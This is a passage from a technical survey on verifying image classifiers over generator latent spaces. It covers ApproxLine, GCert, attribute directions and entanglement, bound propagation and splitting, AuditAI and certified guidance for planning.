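A probabilistic statement is much easier to obtain than a deterministic proof, because a deterministic proof requires every segment and box in the final list to pass. Suppose 2,000 boxes of equal weight reach the output and one of them crosses the decision boundary. The deterministic analysis then proves nothing, even if the crossing is only an effect of the relaxation. The probabilistic analysis still proves that the property holds on at least 99.95% of the line. Both analyses use the same segments and boxes, so the probabilistic one requires no extra work on the network.

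### What a share of the line leaves out

A statement about 99.95% of a line is weaker than a proof for the whole line, and how much weaker depends on how the remaining codes might arise. If an attacker can choose the code, the length of the failing stretch hardly matters. A shorter stretch is harder to find, but the attacker needs only one point in it.

If the codes arise by chance, the share is informative only to the extent that all parts of the line are equally likely. Equal steps in latent space may not produce equal changes in the image. For example, a generated head might make half of its turn within the middle tenth of the line, and a classifier that fails on exactly that half would still be right on 90% of the codes.

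The definition of ApproxLine allows other distributions on the line, but the experiments use only the uniform one. A user who knows roughly how real inputs are distributed can still use the result to bound the real failure rate. If at most 0.1% of the line fails, and no part of the line is more than ten times as likely in practice as under the uniform distribution, the real failure rate is at most 1%.

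The share also depends on where the line ends. In the moustache experiment, the answer on "NoBeard" is wrong on about 16.5% of a line that runs to twice the moustache vector. If all the failures lie at the far end, they begin at about 1.67 times the vector, and a line that stopped at the vector would have a perfect score. Averaging over attributes can obscure even larger failures, because a mean consistency of 95% over 40 attributes is possible when two of them fail on almost the entire line.

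### Checking the classifier, the generator or their agreement

ApproxLine analyses the generator and the detector together, so the result is about the pair. According to Mirman and colleagues, someone who trusts one of the two can use the analysis to test the other. The moustache experiment tests the detector in this way, and the comparison of turning heads tests the generator. Someone who trusts neither can still measure how consistent they are with each other.

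A high score in that last case is weak evidence that either network is right. Attribute consistency compares the detector's output along the line with its output at the start, so a detector that wrongly finds a beard at every point gets a perfect score. The two networks may also have the same weaknesses, since both were trained on the same photographs.

Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder fails to reproduce the variations of an attribute, verification may make the classifier appear insensitive to that attribute when it is not. In the extreme case, a decoder that produced the same face for every code on the line would give perfect consistency with any detector. It would also be the easiest decoder to verify, because every code on the line would map to the same point in pixel space.

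A low score is ambiguous in a different way, as "NoBeard" shows. It counts against the detector only if the moustache vector changes only the moustache. Yuan and colleagues later made this kind of independence between changes one of the two properties they require of a latent space before using it for certification.

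## How can one latent direction be made to stand for one visible change?

A certificate for "opening the eyes" covers the images G(z + δv), where G is the generator, z is the latent code of a face, and δ sets how far the eyes open. The vector v is an attribute direction, a latent vector along which one visible attribute is meant to change. If moving along v also makes the face older, a failure may be due to the change in age, and a successful proof does not cover a face whose eyes open while its age stays the same.

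Researchers call this mixing of attributes entanglement. How much of it a direction contains depends on how someone found the direction.

### Directions from labelled images

The simplest method needs an encoder and a set of labelled images. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) takes the difference between the average code of all images that have an attribute and the average code of all images that lack it. Mirman and colleagues computed their moustache vector this way from 80,000 photographs.

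The difference also picks up anything else that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose that smiling adds a vector s to a face's code, that being male adds a vector m, and that nothing else matters. The method then returns

v = s + [P(male | smiling) − P(male | not smiling)] m.

Suppose men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 50% of the others. Then v = s − 0.15m, so a step along v adds a smile and makes the face slightly more feminine. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes a smile vector with this kind of gender bias, computed from the CelebA photographs. The paper corrects this bias by repeating images from the smaller groups until smiling is equally common among men and women, which makes the coefficient of m zero.

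The formula may also explain the failure on "NoBeard" along the moustache vector. If people with moustaches have beards more often than people without moustaches, the vector also partly encodes beards.

Balancing becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) sorts images by every combination of m yes-or-no attributes, which gives 2^m groups. CelebA's 40 attributes would give about a trillion. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balances only two attributes, smiling and male, when computing vectors for the others.

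Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found attribute directions by training a linear classifier instead of comparing averages. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with an attribute detector, and trained the classifier on the latent codes of the clearest examples. Its boundary is a flat surface in latent space, and the attribute direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to that surface. For each of five attributes, the classifier was right on over 95% of clear examples held back for testing. On the full range of generated faces, accuracy fell to between 75% for age and 90% for pose. The full range includes ambiguous faces, which matter for certification because a segment from one state of an attribute to the other has to pass through them.

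The cosine of the angle between two such directions measures how far a step along one also moves the code along the other. Shen and colleagues found cosines of 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. They trace these overlaps to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. Their remedy is to subtract the overlap:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂.

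The new direction is perpendicular to n₂, so a step along it keeps the code at the same distance from the second boundary. On one GAN, this made it possible to age a face without making it more masculine.

The remedy did not work everywhere. StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, converts the latent code into a second vector before generating the image. In the space of these second vectors, moving along the age direction also added eyeglasses. The age and eyeglasses directions were already almost perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore still produce overlapping changes.

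### Training the generator with labels

Training can also reserve parts of the latent code for particular attributes. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses the generator GAN-control, which is trained with the help of an attribute classifier. Separate parts of its code control pose, age, hair colour, illumination and expression. Another part encodes the person's identity, and one more encodes everything else, such as the background. Age is a single number, so an interval of ages is already a line segment in the latent space. Expression takes up 64 numbers, so a proof covering every expression would need a 64-dimensional latent set, which exact line analysis cannot handle.

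*CAD-VAE* (2025) addresses attributes that are correlated in the data. It uses separate codes for a target attribute, such as smiling, and a sensitive one, such as gender, so that a user can change either without changing the other.

Instead of a latent direction, *Interpretable but Fragile?* uses two numbers for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. An extra encoder and decoder in the middle of a trained GAN compress the image's features into these numbers, and swapping a concept's two numbers flips the concept. The certificate covers every way of flipping up to a given number of concepts. It holds with a stated confidence and applies only to a classifier averaged over random flips.

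For bird photographs, that generator has 15 concepts, so one starting image has only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 variants. A computer could run the original classifier on all of them, which would give a deterministic guarantee without averaging. But each concept is either on or off, so neither averaging nor checking every variant covers a bird halfway between two states.

### Directions from the generator's Jacobian

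Directions can also come from the generator alone, without labels. The Jacobian J is a matrix that lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the latent code. For a small step of length α along a unit vector n,

‖G(z + αn) − G(z)‖² ≈ α² nᵀJᵀJn.

The eigenvectors nᵢ of JᵀJ are perpendicular. The one with the largest eigenvalue changes the image most per step, and those with eigenvalues near zero hardly change it. The changes they make in pixel space are also perpendicular, at least for small steps, because (Jnᵢ)ᵀ(Jnⱼ) = λⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ = 0.

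To change only the mouth, *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) computes the Jacobian for the pixels of the mouth region. The directions that change the mouth most may also alter other features of the image, such as the colour of the face, so the paper looks for directions that change the mouth but have eigenvalues near zero for the rest of the image. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) uses a related method to find a direction that changes the size of the nose.

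*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) extends the idea from GANs to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, and finds that the leading directions again correspond to visible attributes. In every case the method does not label the directions, so a person has to look at the images and decide what each direction means.

### How GCert turns a change into a segment

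GCert is the framework that Yuan and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. It represents many kinds of visible change in the same form, as directions in the latent space of a generator. The code published with the paper, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, shows how the generator learns each kind:

| Kind of change | Example | How the generator learns it |
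|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Rotation | Training images include randomly rotated copies |
| Weather | Fog | Training uses images with a simulated weather filter |
| Style | An artistic style | Training requires that converting an image to the style and back restores it |
| Perceptual | Opening or closing the eyes | Ordinary training, because photographs already contain the variation |

GCert requires independence and continuity in the latent space. Independence means that different changes lie along perpendicular directions, so vᵢᵀvⱼ = 0 for any two. For changes to the whole image, GCert finds these directions with a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J, which gives the eigenvectors of JᵀJ.

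A change to one part of the image must also leave the background unchanged. For a small step along a latent direction v, this means J_b v = 0, where J_b is the Jacobian for the background pixels. The program projects each candidate direction onto the directions that approximately satisfy this condition. The user marks the part to be changed with a box. For the eyes, the code uses a box 20 pixels high and 115 wide, which covers about 3.5% of a 256 × 256 image.

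Continuity means that codes between two codes produce images between the two images. This asks for more than continuity in the mathematical sense, which ReLU generators already have. To encourage it, GCert adds a penalty to the generator's training loss. The program draws two random codes z₁ and z₂ and a random fraction γ, and computes the code in between, z_γ = (1 − γ)z₁ + γz₂. The penalty is the mean over all pixels of

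[G(z_γ) − (1 − γ)G(z₁) − γG(z₂)]².

The published code has the opposite sign on the G(z₁) term, apparently by mistake. At γ = 0, that version compares the first image with its own negative, so the penalty disappears only if every pixel is zero.

Once a change has a direction v, its latent set is the segment {z + δv : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max}. GCert passes this segment to existing verifiers. ExactLine gives a complete analysis, GenProve gives probabilistic bounds, and ERAN performs incomplete verification with convex relaxations.

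Restricting a complete analysis to a line segment keeps the amount of computation polynomial. For a fixed number of layers l, the bound of d^l pieces on a line is polynomial in the width d, whereas the computation over a full-dimensional set can be exponential. A polynomial number of pieces can still be too many to fit in a computer's memory, as happened with the earlier face networks.

### What "complete" refers to

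A complete GCert result shows whether the property holds for every latent code on one segment, for one generator and one classifier, in exact arithmetic. It does not cover images off that segment, including other photographs of the same person opening their eyes.

Certifying the classifier along each of two directions separately does not certify it for both changes at once. Let a and b, both between 0 and 1, measure how far a head turns and how far its eyes close, and suppose the classifier's margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). The margin stays at 1 if only one change is made, but falls to −1 when both are at full strength, so the classifier is wrong. This can happen even if the two directions are orthogonal, because the classifier can still respond to the combination. Covering every combination of the two changes requires a two-dimensional latent set.

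### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues evaluated GCert on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, driving scenes and CelebA faces. The face network predicts whether two photographs show the same person, which makes entanglement especially awkward. If a direction for opening the eyes also alters identity, the network's answer should change at some point, and a verifier that checks for a constant answer would report that correct change as a failure.

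Yuan and colleagues describe GCert's representation of the inputs as precise. A more precise input set contains fewer images without the intended change, so a verifier is less likely to fail because of them.

The published code checks that generated images show the intended geometric change by computing the smallest rectangle that encloses the object. The rectangle's tilt and size measure rotation and scale independently of the classifier. This method cannot measure changes in expression or style.

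For weather, how closely the certified changes match real conditions depends on the filter as well as the generator. Image-processing software adds the fog to the training images, so even with a perfect generator, the certificate would cover simulated fog, which may not resemble the fog in front of a car's camera.

### Do orthogonal directions give independent changes?

The StyleGAN age direction is evidence that orthogonality is not enough to isolate one visible change. Shen and colleagues found that direction with labels. GCert uses the Jacobian instead, which avoids errors from unbalanced groups of labelled images. But the generator learned from the same unbalanced photographs. If nearly all the old faces in them wore glasses, it may have learned to draw old age and glasses together, and its Jacobian would then show them as one change.

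Perpendicular changes in pixel space also do not guarantee that each latent direction stands for one visible change. Greying hair and wrinkles around the eyes affect different pixels, so they can be perpendicular, yet both make a person look older. Conversely, a single direction can combine two changes within the box around the eyes, opening the eyes and adding wrinkles without changing the background.

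When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular vectors in the plane of their eigenvectors are equally valid, so the decomposition may return a direction that mixes two visible changes. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near z, so a direction that at first changes just the eyes may also change the background further along the segment.

A user can test the independence of any GCert segment by running the proof on an attribute detector instead of the classifier, as in the moustache experiment. The test is only as reliable as the detector. For example, a detector that uses glasses to predict age will wrongly indicate ageing when only the glasses change.

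Recent papers on image generation suggest that the problem persists. *CompSlider* (2025) gives users a slider for each attribute and trains with a loss that discourages one slider from affecting the others. It reports 14.04% entanglement by its own measure, compared with nearly 30% for earlier methods. This is a clear improvement for editing pictures, but a certificate built on such a slider would still often cover unintended changes.

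*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compares the pairs of attributes that people keep apart with those that Stable Diffusion keeps apart. In one set of the model's image features, pairs that people separate were often entangled. In another, the opposite mismatch, where the model separates pairs that people do not, was somewhat more common. Whether a direction changes one attribute without changing another may therefore depend on which layer's values are used as the latent code.

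Correlated attributes also make independence harder to measure. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses a score for the 40 CelebA attributes that is higher when one latent dimension predicts an attribute much better than any other dimension does. Only attributes that are nearly independent of all the others in the data can count towards the score, so it leaves out the correlated attributes, which are the most likely to mislead a certificate. The score also measures how well a latent dimension predicts an attribute, whereas certification depends on how changing that dimension affects the image.

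*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) gives a condition that allows for correlation. Let z_q be the code for attribute q, z_−q the codes for the other attributes, and m_q the mode, a finer variant of the attribute than its label records. If the codes are properly separated, then

I(z_q ; z_−q | m_q) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, once the mode is known, the code for one attribute reveals nothing more about the others. The codes may still be correlated overall, as age and glasses are among real people. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can expose a bad latent space but cannot certify a good one.

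### Is a straight segment enough?

A segment contains one image for each value of δ, but real eyes can open in many ways. One eyelid may move before the other, or the eyebrows may rise at the same time. Even with a perfect generator, a proof for one segment therefore covers only one way the eyes can open.

The continuity penalty also creates a conflict. It is zero when the intermediate image is the pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images. For example, the two-pixel generator built from the loan network has end images (0, 4) and (2, 0), and its halfway image is (0.5, 1). The halfway blend is (1, 2), so the penalty is (0.5² + 1²)/2 = 0.625. Training can remove this penalty by straightening the generator's path between the end images.

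For a turning head, a straight path through pixel space produces images that overlay the starting and final poses, like a double exposure. The rest of the training loss discourages such images, because the GAN's discriminator should recognise them as fake. Training therefore reaches a compromise between straightness and realism. Straighter paths probably have fewer linear pieces, so a strong penalty on curved paths could reduce the computation needed for a certificate but also make its images less realistic.

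The length of the segment also matters. Shen and colleagues found that moving a code too far from an attribute's boundary produces a face that no longer looks like the same person. They used a distance of 5 as the threshold. Random codes almost never lie that far out, so the generator has had little training there. A user can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller δ_max, but the certificate then covers a smaller change.

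### Using text instead of a generator

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, object that training a generator for each kind of change takes too much data. This applies less to GCert's perceptual changes, which come from an ordinary generator, though that generator's training photographs must still contain the variation. Yang and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which maps images and texts to vectors of length 1 in a shared space and assigns each image to the class whose text vector is closest.

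Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in that space. The method splits the image's vector into a part in the plane and a part perpendicular to it, then rotates the first part by an angle φ and leaves the second unchanged. The difference between two class scores along this path is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the image and the two classes. A program can solve for every angle at which the prediction might change. In one example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa". Yang and colleagues call this certificate complete, and say explicitly that it is complete only under the chosen transformation.

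The choice of prompts can also introduce entanglement. If two prompts differ in more than the intended attribute, the path between them can include unintended changes, so the experiments use prompts that differ in a single descriptor. Yang and colleagues also allow for a mismatch between text and images. If the true image vector may lie up to a distance ε from the path, the prediction still holds wherever the predicted class outscores each other class by more than ε times the distance between the two class vectors. The user has to choose ε, and the paper does not estimate it from real images.

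Yang and colleagues tested the paths against reference sequences of images that show the intended change. They measured the share of each path on which the prediction stays the same. For texture changes in pet photographs, that share differed from the reference by 7.4 percentage points on average for the text-based path and 18.1 for a straight blend of the two end images. For background changes in aircraft photographs, the blend did slightly better, at 13.0 points against 14.9. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they fitted the reference as an arc in the same space. They did not include GCert in the comparison.

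With GCert, a user can generate the image at any point on the segment and see whether only the eyes have changed. The text-based path has no generator to turn its intermediate vectors into images, so Yang and colleagues illustrate them with the most similar photographs from a dataset.

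## How are bounds carried through a generator and a classifier together?

GCert certifies one line at a time. For latent sets with two or more dimensions, verifiers can use bound propagation, which carries guaranteed limits on neuron values from layer to layer. The image layer, where the generator ends and the classifier begins, is the difficult point in a composed network. This is because the pixels of a generated image depend on one another, and separate limits on each pixel don't capture those dependencies.

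### What boxes lose at the image layer

Suppose a generator maps one latent number z between −1 and 1 to two pixels, G(z) = (z, z), and the classifier's margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels. The two pixels are always equal, so the margin is 0.5 for every z.

Interval arithmetic records only that each pixel lies between −1 and 1, so it must allow for x₁ = −1 together with x₂ = 1, an image the generator never makes. The lower bound on the margin is then −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which is negative and so does not prove robustness.

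A method that keeps the formulas x₁ = z and x₂ = z can substitute them into the margin, which gives the exact value, z − z + 0.5 = 0.5.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for networks without ReLUs. Suppose two layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and each input can move by up to ε in either direction. The size of the smallest correct output box depends on |W₂W₁|, while the size of a box computed layer by layer depends on |W₂||W₁|. The layer-by-layer box can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. In the example, the smallest box has a half-width of 0 and the layer-by-layer box has a half-width of 2.

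Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the two sizes. For two layers of random weights with 500 neurons between them, it is about 0.056, so the layer-by-layer box is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth. For six such layers, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002.

Training can improve tightness but may reduce accuracy. One small image classifier had a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2% after training on adversarial examples, compared with 0.803 and 63.0% after training with interval bounds. A generator trained for tight boxes might well lose image quality too.

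Some verifiers still bound the generator's output with a box before analysing the next network. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) studies a generator whose noise interferes with a communication system. The method computes a lower and an upper bound for each component of the noise, then analyses the communication networks on the resulting box. The box can lead to spurious counterexamples, so the method checks them in an extra step.

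### Linear bounds in the latent code

Two closely related methods preserve the relations between pixels, at least approximately. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Both bound every neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. When the network is a generator followed by a classifier, the earliest values are the latent code.

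In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs whose input can change sign need an approximation. If such an input y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the methods use

λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. For the lower bound, the program chooses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Using both lower bounds would be more precise, but the number of combinations could double with each neuron in the next step.

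That step is back-substitution. To find a lower bound on the margin, the program starts with the margin's formula in terms of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper bound if it is negative. It then repeats this for the layer before, through the classifier, the image layer and the generator, until only the latent code z remains:

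margin ≥ a·z + c.

Here a is a vector of coefficients and c is a constant. The smallest value of the right-hand side has a simple formula. If z can move by up to rᵢ in dimension i around a centre z₀, the guaranteed margin is

a·z₀ + c − Σ rᵢ|aᵢ|.

For a ball of radius ε, the last term becomes ε times a norm of a. For an ℓ2 ball, this norm is the Euclidean length of a. The same calculation therefore works for both axis and region specifications.

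The program bounds the margin directly because subtracting separate bounds on the outputs can give a looser result. In a small network that Singh and colleagues work through by hand, the first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference. Back-substitution on the difference gives a lower bound of 1, which proves that the first output is always larger.

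CROWN takes little computation compared with exact methods. Zhang and colleagues report about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. The time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so analyzing a generator and an equally deep and wide classifier together takes about four times as long as analyzing the classifier alone. CROWN also bounds smooth functions such as the sigmoid between two lines, although a generator that ends in a sigmoid layer often needs further refinement.

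### Where linear bounds become loose

The first example is exact only because it has no ReLUs. Let the generator instead be G(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(z)), with the same classifier. The pixels are still equal and the margin is still 0.5. But the program relaxes the two ReLUs separately, so each pixel lies somewhere between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The lower bound on the margin is

0 − (z + 1)/2 + 0.5 = −z/2,

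which falls to −0.5 at z = 1. Choosing λ = 1 for both neurons also gives −0.5, and so do boxes. The program knows that both pixels depend on z but has lost the fact that they are equal.

Linear bounds have a more basic limit on large latent sets. They describe a convex set, so a relaxation that covers a face and its mirror image also contains the pixelwise average of the two. Dividing the latent set can exclude that averaged image, but better linear bounds cannot.

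### Splitting the latent set

In the last example, one cut at z = 0 is enough for linear bounds. Both pixels are exactly 0 on the left half and exactly z on the right half, and the margin is 0.5 on each half.

Boxes also improve with splitting, but more slowly. In the first example, cutting the interval into n equal pieces limits each pixel to a range of width 2/n, so the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.5 − 2/n. With four pieces the bound is 0, which is not quite enough for a proof, and with five it is 0.1, which is enough.

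The number of pieces grows exponentially with the latent dimension. Suppose a generator copies each of k latent numbers into its own pair of pixels, and the margin is 0.5 plus the average difference within the pairs. Five pieces along each dimension still suffice, but they make 5^k boxes, which is 625 for four dimensions, about 9.8 million for ten and more than 10²² for 32. Cutting unevenly would not help much, because every successful box must have sides that average less than 0.5, so its volume is below 0.5^k. The whole latent set has volume 2^k, so at least 4^k boxes are necessary. Linear bounds prove the same property in one piece for any k, so tighter bounds can greatly reduce the amount of splitting.

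Singh and colleagues used the same idea for rotated images. Their analysis was too imprecise over the full range of angles, so they divided the range into smaller ones and proved the property on each. A low-dimensional latent set makes this approach possible for image changes that have no formula.

Programs usually decide where to split the problem as they run. The general method is branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a common framework for earlier verifiers. The program computes a lower bound on the margin for each piece of the problem. If the bound is positive, it discards the piece as proved. If it finds an actual input with a negative margin, it stops with a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the piece and continues.

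A verifier for a composed network can split either the latent set or a neuron's behaviour. Splitting a neuron creates one case in which its ReLU is off and another in which it is on. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that the verifier need not split a ReLU once it has found that only one case is possible.

Splitting the input has the advantage that a smaller latent set tightens the bounds in every layer of the generator and the classifier. In the two-ReLU example, fixing the first ReLU as on adds the constraint z ≥ 0, but this helps with the second ReLU only if the program also recalculates that ReLU's bounds. Otherwise, the margin's lower bound is z/2, whose minimum is 0, and the proof still fails. Bunel and colleagues point out that updating earlier layers in this way is harder after a neuron split than after an input split. *Incremental Verification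 of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function, whereas neuron splitting gives a complete method only for piecewise-linear ones.

For ordinary images, however, neuron splitting works better than input splitting, because an image has thousands of input dimensions. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for such data and reports that neuron splitting scales better. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) finds that the tool's input splitting works well only when the input has few dimensions.

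A composed network has unusually few inputs for its number of neurons, which affects whether to split the latent set or the neurons. The face networks that Mirman and colleagues analysed have nearly 99,000 neurons between them but only 32 latent dimensions. If only a few latent dimensions vary, as in the aircraft controller with four inputs, splitting the latent set is the natural choice. If all 32 vary, cutting each one once already gives over four billion pieces, so the program has to choose its cuts well or split neurons instead.

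The simplest rule for splitting a piece is to cut its longest side. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this rule doesn't account for how the network's output depends on each input, and describes an alternative that estimates how much each cut would improve the bound. The choice of rule should matter particularly for generators, because some latent directions change the whole image while others hardly change it.

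### AuditAI: a classifier inside the latent space

AuditAI, the framework from *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoids carrying bounds through the image layer. According to the paper, carrying them through a generator and then a classifier would probably make the bounds on the pixels far too wide. AuditAI instead trains a classifier that shares an encoder e with the generative model. The encoder turns an image x into a latent code, and a small network h with five fully connected layers turns the code into class scores. The classifier's prediction is therefore h(e(x)), and the verifier analyses only h.

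The training loss has one term for correct predictions, one that keeps the generative model working, and one for certification. The certification term uses CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds, to bound the class scores over a latent set around each training code. Training then uses the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others, so that h learns to give the right answer even with those scores.

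The user states requirements as unit tests, such as "the classifier still detects glasses when the pose changes by this much". The experiments used four image collections: ImageNet objects, chest X-rays from CheXpert, faces from Flickr and photographs of towers. The main measure is verified error, the share of test images for which the program cannot prove that the classifier is right over the whole latent set. The columns below give the size of that set as a percentage of a reference size, which differs between ImageNet and the other collections.

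| Task | Latent variation | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Within the class | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| X-rays, pneumonia | Within the class | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Faces, glasses | Pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Faces, glasses | Expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Towers, vegetation | Clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Towers, vegetation | Brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

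Each column comes from a classifier trained for that size of latent set, so a row does not describe how one classifier degrades.

The X-ray results are the easiest to interpret because the paper also tested whether the images looked real. People shown a real and a generated X-ray side by side could not reliably tell them apart for latent sets up to 50% size. At 50%, the program certified about 88% of the test images for pneumonia. At 200%, people identified the generated image more than 70% of the time, and the paper advises against reporting certificates for that range.

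The comparison with training on pixel changes is less clear because the paper's introduction and results disagree. According to the introduction, AuditAI tolerates 25% larger image changes on ImageNet at a verified accuracy of 88%. In the results, the advantage is 20% and 0.88 is the verified error. The table above supports the results section, which would mean that both methods certified only about 12% of the images at that setting.

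### What the AuditAI proof covers

The proof shows that h gives the right class for every code in the latent set. The deployed classifier computes h(e(x)), so the guarantee covers every image, real or generated, that the encoder e maps into that set. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the generator.

However, the proof does not show which images those are. Suppose the latent set represents a head turning by up to 30 degrees. If the encoder maps a photograph of a head at 20 degrees to a code outside the set, the proof does not cover that photograph, and the classifier may get it wrong. Even the generator's own images are not automatically covered. For a code z in the set, the classifier computes h(e(G(z))), and e(G(z)) may differ from z because inversion is approximate.

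An image can also pass the proposed deployment check when its latent code lies outside every set that the program verified. The paper combines the latent intervals of all training images into one range per unit test, using their averages and standard deviations, and a user checks whether a new image's code lies in that range along the relevant dimension. The code's other dimensions may be quite different from those in the verified sets. Running the verifier again around the new code would close this gap and should be quick for a network with five layers.

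One experiment tested certified classifiers on real brightness changes, made directly to the pixels. The paper reports that 96 of 1,000 certified images were open to attack in pixel space at the 25% size and 85 at the 75% size. But the test was CROWN-IBP, which can fail to prove an image robust even when no attack exists, so these numbers are better read as counts of images without a pixel certificate.

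AuditAI also cannot audit a finished third-party classifier, because the classifier has to share the generative model's encoder from the start. Carrying bounds through the generator and classifier together is harder, but it works with a classifier trained separately.

### Certified guidance: searching for safe latent sets

The same tools can be used to choose a latent set instead of checking a given one. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) does this for generators that produce routes for vehicles and drones. The user writes a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always keep away from the walls" and "eventually reach the goal". The method attaches this requirement to the generator in place of a classifier.

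The search starts from a random code and follows the gradient to one whose route satisfies the requirement by a wide margin. The program places a small box around this code, with a half-width of 0.01 in every latent dimension. Interval bounds were too loose to be useful, so the program uses CROWN to check that every code in the box gives a route that satisfies the requirement. If the proof succeeds, the program widens the box by 0.005 and tries again, until a proof fails or the box meets another box. It repeats the search up to 20 times for a GAN and keeps the certified boxes.

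Let B be the union of these boxes and p the original distribution of codes. The modified generator draws codes only from B, with density p(z)/p(B). Every route it produces therefore satisfies the requirement, and any two codes in B keep their relative likelihood.

Giacomarra and colleagues compared this with the unmodified generator and with ordinary guidance, which follows the gradient for each new route but proves nothing. The table gives the share of the GAN's routes that satisfied the requirement:

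| Task | Unmodified | Ordinary guidance | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left turn at a crossroads | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Obstacles | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Drone over a city | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The unmodified GAN often failed even where its training routes contained no collisions. The perfect scores in the last column follow from the proofs, so they are less informative than how much of the generator's variety the certified boxes keep. The maze GAN produces routes of 24 steps, and Giacomarra and colleagues match the latent dimension to the route length. In 24 dimensions, a box around the centre with a half-width of 0.1 contains less than one part in 10²⁶ of a standard normal distribution. A half-width of 1 raises this to only about one part in 10,000. A few certified boxes can therefore provide safe routes while leaving out nearly everything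 the generator could produce.

Giacomarra and colleagues argue that the certified routes remain typical of the generator because their codes are about as likely as those from ordinary guidance, or more likely. This holds for the GANs, but for diffusion models the certified codes were less likely in all three tasks tested. High likelihood also does not show that the routes are varied. Each guarantee covers only one starting position, so a different start requires a new search.

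The certified GAN generates 200 routes in about half a second, but the proofs take much longer. One check takes about two minutes for a GAN and two hours for a diffusion model with only six denoising steps. Widening a box from 0.01 to 0.1 requires 18 further checks, or about 36 minutes for the GAN and 36 hours for the diffusion model. The drone task was infeasible for diffusion because a diffusion model needs as many latent dimensions as output dimensions, and the three-dimensional routes also required more denoising steps.

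## Can robustness be certified against changes learned from real data?

Attribute directions depend on the variation a generator happened to learn. A user can instead certify a classifier against a particular change, such as fog, by training a generator on examples of that change. Wong and Kolter showed how to turn such examples into a latent ball around each image, and Wu and colleagues then proved properties of classifiers over these balls.

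### Learning the set from pairs

The generator is a conditional VAE trained on pairs of images, each with an original x and a changed version of it. Because the decoder G also receives the original, the latent code only has to describe the change. Wong and Kolter say this avoids the blurring common in VAEs.

A new image comes without a changed version to encode, so its certificate has to rely on the prior network, which sees only x. Training therefore pulls the prior towards the encoder, with a loss of two terms:

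reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior's distribution).

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and the weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. If the difference is small, a ball around the prior's centre contains codes for realistic changes. Wong and Kolter prove a version of this, assuming training reaches a low enough loss. The learned perturbation set is then the region specification {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior's centre and spread.

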